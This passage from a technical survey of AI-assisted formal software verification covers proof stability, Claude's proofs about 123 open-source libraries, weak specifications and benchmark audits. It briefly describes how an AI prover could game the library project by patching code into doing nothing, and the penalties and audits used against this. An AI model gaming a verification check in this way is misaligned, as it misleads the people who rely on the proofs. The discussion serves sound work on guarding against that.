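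Their own system, CodeNova, breaks the English description into constraints and translates these into a specification. It then uses the verifier's errors to repair the program. CodeNova raised scores on every measure, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best with it among the four models tested.

Benchmark scores in this area quickly become outdated. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex were already available in May 2026, and later that year agents completed proofs hundreds of times longer than any in VeriContest.

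### Proofs that break when the code changes

A proof concerns one version of a program, but programmers keep changing their code. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether a proof still works after a change that preserves the program's behaviour. They took 185 tasks from VERINA, a Lean benchmark, and automatically rewrote the programs in five ways, producing 458 variants. For each variant, Lean proved that the old and new programs agree on every input. Mandiga and Li then checked the old proof, unchanged, against the new program.

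The table gives the percentage of proofs that still worked. The reference proofs come from VERINA's creators, and the others from three open models specialised in theorem proving.

| Change to the program | Reference proofs | Model proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100 | 100 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2 | 10–25 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2 | 20–25 |
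| Swap two operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18.2 | 54.5–60.6 |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 66.7 | 87.5–100 |

The program `mx` shows why helper functions cause so much trouble. Suppose a programmer moves its body into a new function:

```
def body (a b : Nat) : Nat := a + (b - a)
def mx (a b : Nat) : Nat := body a b
```

The line `unfold mx` now turns `mx a b` into `body a b`, which `omega` again treats as an unknown number, so the proof fails even though the result is unchanged. Changing the line to `unfold mx body` fixes the proof.

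Changing a single name is often enough to repair a proof. Mandiga and Li did this to fix 51 of 54 eligible reference proofs and 58 of 85 eligible model proofs that had failed after a helper function was introduced. Even without a repair, if the specification describes what the program computes, the old proof can be combined with a proof that the old and new versions agree on every input to certify the new version. Mandiga and Li left these proofs of agreement out of the files because they wanted to test the old proofs alone.

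On tasks where both kinds of proof were available, the model proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than the reference proofs. This comparison covers only 21 to 25 short programs without recursion, and 45 of the 46 reference proofs begin by unfolding the program's definition, the step that a helper function disrupts. The models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and none produced a valid proof for more than 16.4% of the tasks in five attempts. Whether an old proof survives matters less for a stronger model that can write a new one after every change.

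### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

The largest application of the loop to existing software became public in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes joint work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an outside account of the method and its weaknesses.

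The project avoided writing specifications by hand. Many open-source libraries already have fuzz harnesses, small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these into theorems in the following steps:

1. They compile the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. Additional checks in the code turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
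2. A program combines the executable with a mathematical model of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the executable never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The program then generates a new theorem for the patched version, and Claude proves that instead.

The fourth step makes cheating possible, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The system therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

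Each theorem shows that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory error or failed assertion. This holds whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever the program's data lies in memory. Some harnesses also check that compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original, and their theorems include that property.

According to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical executable has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines, because the proof kernel checks them. For comparison, the verified operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Computation is still a significant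 expense, and Lim and colleagues list the token cost of generating proofs among the things further work must reduce.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Some of the bugs occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. OpenNET also describes two proofs that go beyond the absence of crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and verified it with Verus against a formal description of Python's behavior. The Rust interpreter gave the same result as the standard Python interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the rest were known edge cases.

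### What the library proofs assume

When theorems are proved directly about machine code, the user doesn't have to trust the compiler. The proof can also cover the support code in the executable, whereas the theorems about lean-zip did not cover Lean's runtime. The user still has to trust the harness, the model of the processor and operating system, and Rocq's kernel with the platform it runs on. That model omits multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faulty hardware.

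Another project shows that a processor model can itself contain errors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code to write a proof about xv6, a small operating system. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model the proof relied on. The proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 8,725 instructions, more than five times as many lines per instruction as a typical library proof. People also did much more of the planning. They designed the overall method and the intermediate specifications, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

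Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, and a theorem about one executable does not directly apply to another. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof of this kind for an x86 program. The proof covers the behaviour of a Linux process from start to finish, including the standard C library.

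Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. It usually calls a few of the library's functions in a fixed order, and the theorem covers only those calls. Their example is a small library that reads data in chunks. Its read function is supposed to stop at the end of the data, but it compares the requested length with the total length instead of the remaining length.

Suppose the data has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is fine. On the second, only 24 bytes remain, but the function compares the request with the full 64 bytes, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. A harness that reads only once never triggers the error. The theorem about that harness is true even though the library is unsafe for a program that uses it correctly.

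Lim and colleagues measured the gap in 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the fuzz harnesses referenced 22.1% of a library's functions, ranging from 6.5% for the data-format library cJSON to 58% for zlib. Even a harness that references every function may call them in only one order.

Lim and colleagues instead use a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects a function and an argument, and the harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed file. A theorem about all inputs then covers every permitted sequence of calls. An AI agent wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries from their code and documentation, and people reviewed the harnesses. On average, the harnesses include 89.3% of a library's functions. Lim and colleagues found new bugs just by running tests with them.

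Theorems about the new harnesses are harder to prove, and Lim and colleagues published these theorems as open challenges. A proof must now cover every permitted sequence of calls instead of one fixed sequence, so the prover has to find an invariant that holds after any of them and show that every function preserves it. For the chunk reader, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the data. Real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory and about which part of a program owns each buffer.

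### Combining a model with a solver

Norman and Avigad would leave work such as finding an invariant to a language model. They propose that the model reason forward from known facts and suggest useful lemmas, while a solver such as Canonical finds the short terms that connect them.

This idea is appealing because the search grows exponentially with the length of the term. At Canonical's average branching factor of 1.6, reaching a term of 100 symbols takes about 1.6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ partial terms, or about four million years at 2.1 million per second. If a model could divide the proof into five lemmas of 20 symbols each, each lemma would take only about 12,000 partial terms, and the solver could finish all five in a fraction of a second. These figures ignore the extra search that additional premises would add, but no realistic correction would close the gap.

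For insertion sort, the model would write the function `ins`, which inserts a number into a sorted list, and state the lemmas about it. Canonical would then need to prove only one lemma at a time. Some lemmas still need an induction and a case split, so the model might have to divide them further.

Whether a proposed lemma has a proof is also undecidable in general. Suppose the model proposes that `ins x l` is sorted for every list l, but omits the requirement that l already be sorted. No proof exists, but a timeout would not show this. Testing the lemma on a few small lists could expose the error, since inserting 2 into [3, 1] gives [2, 3, 1], which is not sorted.

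No published experiment appears to combine a language model with Canonical or another complete inhabitation solver. The closest evidence comes from Dafny and Verus, which divide the work similarly: the model writes the program and its invariants, and an SMT solver proves the resulting small statements. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny but only 7.8% in Lean, where it had to construct more of each proof itself. Automation cannot fully explain this gap, because GPT-5.3 Codex scored the same in Verus as in Lean.

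A solver could help a model prove more goals and prove them faster, but it would not make the results more trustworthy. Hammers, tactics such as `omega`, and the models themselves already close many small goals. Canonical is particularly good at constructing functions and induction predicates, so its value to a model depends on how many goals of that kind remain after the other tools have failed. An experiment could measure this by giving the same model the same specifications and computing budget, with and without the solver.

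## What a specification leaves unsaid

A solver may return any inhabitant of the type it receives, including one that the user did not want. If the specification of the maximum lacks the requirement that the result equal a or b, for example, a solver can return the sum:

```
def notMaximum (a b : Nat) : { m : Nat // a ≤ m ∧ b ≤ m } :=
  ⟨a + b, Nat.le_add_right a b, Nat.le_add_left b a⟩
```

A solver may even find this term before the real maximum, since it is shorter and needs no case split.

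The type of the append function constrains only the length of the result, so the function `smear` has that type too:

```
def headOr (x : α) : Vec α k → α
  | vnil => x
  | vcons y _ => y

def smear : Vec α n → Vec α m → Vec α (m + n)
  | vnil, w => w
  | vcons x xs, w =>
      let r := smear xs w
      vcons (headOr x r) r
```

Each step adds one element, so the result has the right length. But the step adds a copy of the first element of the result so far, if there is one, instead of x. Applied to [1, 2] and [3], `smear` returns [3, 3, 3].

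To exclude `smear`, a user can require the first n positions of the result to hold the elements of the first vector in order, and the remaining positions to hold those of the second. Requiring the result to equal `append v w` would be shorter, but the specification would then contain the program, along with any mistake in it. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a system that writes Lean specifications from English, uses a language model to check them for this flaw, and labels those that have it tautological.

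*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Dafny specifications are weak. In the paper, a specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows several outputs for some input. Of 3,910 verified methods, 3,323 had weak specifications. That proportion is inflated because most of the methods come from a benchmark whose creators had a language model write one strong and one weak specification for each task. But many of the specifications meant to be strong were also weak, including 70.2% of those in files with a single method. In a smaller benchmark with specifications judged by people, 51 of 218 were weak.

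One weak specification is for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so Dafny verifies a program that always returns 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

Carefully built systems can also have gaps in their specifications. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system that carried out every request exactly once, although its specification did not require this. When researchers removed the code that filters out repeated requests, the system still passed verification.

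### An audit of 161 problems

CLEVER is a Lean benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, a model writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The model then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three coding agents on the benchmark and scored the results with three terms:

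- A program is *certified* if the agent proves that it meets the given specification.
- A specification is *valid* if it is a defensible reading of the English description, in the judgment of the agent that attempts the equivalence proof.
- A specification is *accepted* if the agent proves it equivalent to the reference.

OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 certified programs for 105 problems but had an accepted specification for only 56 of them. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had nearly the same result, with 104 and 55. GPT-5.4 wrote valid specifications for 100 of its 105 certified problems, but 44 of them had no proof that they matched the reference, which accounts for most of the gap. In 31 of these 44 cases, the reference itself was flawed. In the other 13, the two specifications usually formalised different readings of the same English.

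The audit found flaws in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Some references are so weak that a program can meet them by always returning the same value, which is "YES" for one problem, false for another and −1 for a third. Others are impossible to meet. In a problem about remainders, the reference requires that the modulus p be positive *and* that the result be correct, so no program can meet it when p is 0. It should have required a correct result only *if* p is positive. Fifteen references have this error, with "and" in place of "if", and another 12 lack necessary parentheses.

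Certifying a program against a flawed reference specification often doesn't expose the flaw. GPT-5.4 certified programs against 33 of the flawed references. Claude certified programs against 13 of the 17 references with a flaw that typically weakens a specification, and 21 of the other 64. The agents found most of the flaws by comparing each reference with a specification they had written independently.

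Comparing specifications also leaves a loophole, because CLEVER's equivalence theorem requires that a program meet one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either, the theorem is true no matter how much the specifications differ. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

### Statements that compile

A statement in Lean can compile without expressing what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious first attempt quantifies over all natural numbers a, b and c. It compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

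A mistake that makes a statement too strong is fairly harmless, because every attempt at a proof fails and somebody is likely to notice. A mistake that weakens a statement makes the proof easier. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a model that had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable.

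A formal statement can also be correct but less important than the one a reader expects. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers that paper's main theorem.

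Checking a statement by reading it requires understanding every definition it uses. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, since an error in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false. The same reasoning doesn't apply to program specifications, where a missing requirement leaves the theorem true and easier to prove.

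### Testing a specification with proofs

A user can test a specification before anyone writes a program for it. For the specification of the maximum, three useful tests are

```
satisfiable : ∃ f, Spec f
unique      : ∀ f g, Spec f → Spec g → ∀ a b, f a b = g a b
sample      : ∀ f, Spec f → f 3 5 = 5
```

Each test is a type, so a solver or a language model can search for an inhabitant.

A proof of `satisfiable` shows that the requirements do not contradict each other or the function's type. In one CLEVER problem, the task is to find a root of a polynomial of odd degree, and the output must be a rational number. If the specification requires an exact root, `satisfiable` cannot be proved, because x³ + 2 has no rational root. But a function can exist mathematically without being computable. With the axiom of choice, one can prove in Lean that some function returns true for exactly those machines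 that halt, although no program computes it. To rule out such functions, the user has to require a program that Lean can compile.

The test `unique` requires any two programs that meet the specification to agree on every input. Suppose that f and g both meet the specification for the maximum of a and b. The result of f is either a or b, and g's result is at least as large as both, so it is at least as large as f's. The same argument works with f and g swapped, so the results are equal. Without the last clause, which requires the result to be a or b, the specification fails the test, because the maximum and a + b both meet the remaining clauses but give 5 and 8 for the inputs 3 and 5.

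Silva and colleagues automated this test for Dafny. Their tool generates a method that calls the program twice with the same input, and Dafny must prove the results equal. Dafny checks each call using only the called method's specification, so a proof covers any two programs that meet that specification. If the proof fails, the tool alters the program to look for a version that still verifies but gives a different output for some input. The tool settled 91.3% of the 3,910 cases automatically.

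A specification can be satisfiable and unique and still be wrong. The specification of the minimum is both, but it fails `sample`, because the minimum of 3 and 5 is 3. Sample cases are meaningful only if the specification is satisfiable, since otherwise `sample` and `unique` hold trivially. If the specification has a precondition, the user should also prove that some input satisfies it, because every program would pass with a precondition like 3ˣ = 5.

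Some specifications should fail `unique`. If a user wants any position at which a number occurs in a list, several answers can be right. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found that their system had written two specifications with rules the task did not call for, such as a way to break ties.

Their system replaces most of these proofs with random testing. For each sample case, it checks that the specification permits the input and accepts the expected output, then looks for a wrong output that the specification also accepts. In one example, the program has to decide whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list. The draft specification required only that the list have this property if the answer is true. Testing showed that the specification also accepted "false" for [1, 2, 3], so a program that always answers "false" would pass.

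Random testing is fast but misses many defects. It found 13 defects in VERINA's specifications in nine minutes, while a comparison using an AI prover took about eight hours. In CLEVER, however, Feng and colleagues found 18 defects, far fewer than the 80 flawed references in the later audit. These tests cannot reveal that a specification wrongly excludes an input or output that no sample case covers.

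Another shortcut is to have several people or models write programs from the same specification and see whether the programs agree. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) points out that the programs may agree because their writers all chose the conventional solution, even on points the specification leaves open. A control group that works without the specification can show whether this has happened.

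Language models will probably be used to search for the proofs more often than Canonical. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues had several tools try to prove that 215 correct programs from CLEVER and VERINA met their specifications. Canonical succeeded on none of them, while an agent built on Claude Code succeeded on 191.

### Where undecidability returns

No algorithm can carry out these tests for every specification. For a machine M, consider

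Spec f := ∀ n, f n = 0 ∨ haltsWithin M n = true

If M runs forever, only the function that always returns 0 meets this specification. If M halts after k steps, f k can be any number. An algorithm that could always decide whether a specification fixes the output would therefore solve the halting problem.

Showing that a specification allows more than one output for some input is easier than showing that it never does. If a computer can check whether a given output is allowed, a search will eventually find an input with two allowed outputs if one exists. When a specification never allows more than one output per input, there may be no proof of this, just as some correct programs have no correctness proof.

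Most everyday specifications are far from this limit, but two of CLEVER's 161 problems depend on open mathematical questions. One is to compute the n-th prime Fibonacci number. A program can return an answer for every n only if there are infinitely many such numbers, which nobody has proved. The other depends on the Collatz conjecture.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

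The tests examine a formal specification, but not whether it was translated faithfully from English. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in a certain sense, harder than the halting problem.

Their argument uses a short imaginary textbook passage. The author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ and picks one, p. The author then defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

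The remark is trivial if N exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist and the passage does not define r. A faithful translator, in Bastounis and colleagues' sense, must then decline to translate. So for every polynomial on the list, it has to decide whether N exists.

Polynomial equations in nine unknowns can encode runs of programs, so for k ≥ 9, deciding whether N exists is as hard as deciding whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide this, because it would answer for one input at a time and there are infinitely many. Definitions that alternate more often between "for all" and "there exists" lead to still harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

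Checking the translation with Lean does not solve the problem. Suppose p is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. A translation that uses this function sets r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

The theorem concerns an infinite family of texts taken together, so it implies little about any one specification. For example, a person who reads the passage with p = x₁ + x₂ − n can see at once that N doesn't exist.

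The result also depends on making the translator responsible for checking a hidden assumption. Lean has another function, `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator could use `Nat.find` for every polynomial and leave the existence proof as an open goal. The translation would then be mechanical, and the undecidable part would be the search for a proof. In a program specification, a user would want to see such an assumption stated as a precondition, although one could object that a statement with an open assumption is not what the author wrote.

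Even the shortest specification can differ from what the user intended. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no program can check whether a formula matches the user's intention, because only the user knows it. For example, one CLEVER problem asks for dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether a single-digit month is acceptable. A translator can find this ambiguity and ask the user to settle it.

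The failure rate of translations depends on the material. Feng and colleagues report that their system's specifications departed from the intended meaning in only five of 188 short programming tasks from VERINA. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test on graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who found a fatal error in every translated statement he checked in one of the books, although Meta had counted 56% of that book's statements as translated.

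A written proof and its formal version can differ in their details. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, an estimate in the paper uses four additional derivatives, while the corresponding Lean estimate uses five. This difference matters to mathematicians checking whether the written argument is correct. For the user of a certified program, it doesn't matter which proof the kernel accepted, as long as the specification is right.

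### Running time, memory and secrets

A specification that fixes every output can still allow a program that is far too slow. Lean's logic treats two functions as equal if they return the same output for every input, so bubble sort and merge sort are equal as functions and have the same properties. No specification of the form Spec f can therefore require the faster one. Feng and colleagues note that the existing Lean benchmarks omit constraints on running time. *AuXSpec* uses a language model to judge running time, and the model flags a program as too slow only if a much faster method is known and the program takes more than about ten million steps on the largest permitted input.

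A specification can limit running time only if the user represents it in the logic. Suppose a sorting function returns the sorted list and the number of comparisons it made, and the specification limits this number to n² for a list of length n. Insertion sort meets the limit, because it makes at most 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. But a much slower program that always reports 0 comparisons also meets it, so a solver could return that program instead.

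The program therefore must not control the counter. One solution is to represent programs as data and define an interpreter that counts steps as it runs them. The solver then looks for a program in this representation, with a proof that the interpreter returns the right result within the step limit. This makes the proofs longer, and the step count only roughly indicates running time on a real processor.

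Limiting memory use requires a model of when a program allocates and releases memory. In Lean, much of this depends on the compiler and runtime. Compiled code updates an array in place if nothing else refers to it and copies it otherwise, so a small change to a program can greatly increase its memory use. Even a proof about the machine code, like those for the 123 open-source libraries, needs a way to measure memory use.

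Some information leaks are easier to exclude. Let f take a secret s and a public input p, and let `pub` select the part of the output that an outsider can see. The requirement

∀ s s′ p, pub (f s p) = pub (f s′ p)

ensures that this part does not depend on the secret. Like associativity, this is a requirement on several calls of the function together.

Leaks through running time take more work to rule out. A password check should reveal only whether a guess is right. If it stops at the first wrong character, it takes slightly longer for every correct character at the start of the guess. An attacker who can measure this difference can find a password of eight lower-case letters in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The check still gives the right answer to every guess, so it meets its functional specification.

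The usual way to prevent this leak is to require the program to execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. The proof has to cover the machine code rather than the source code, because a compiler may put the early exit back in. It also has to assume that the time the processor takes for each of these instructions doesn't depend on the data.
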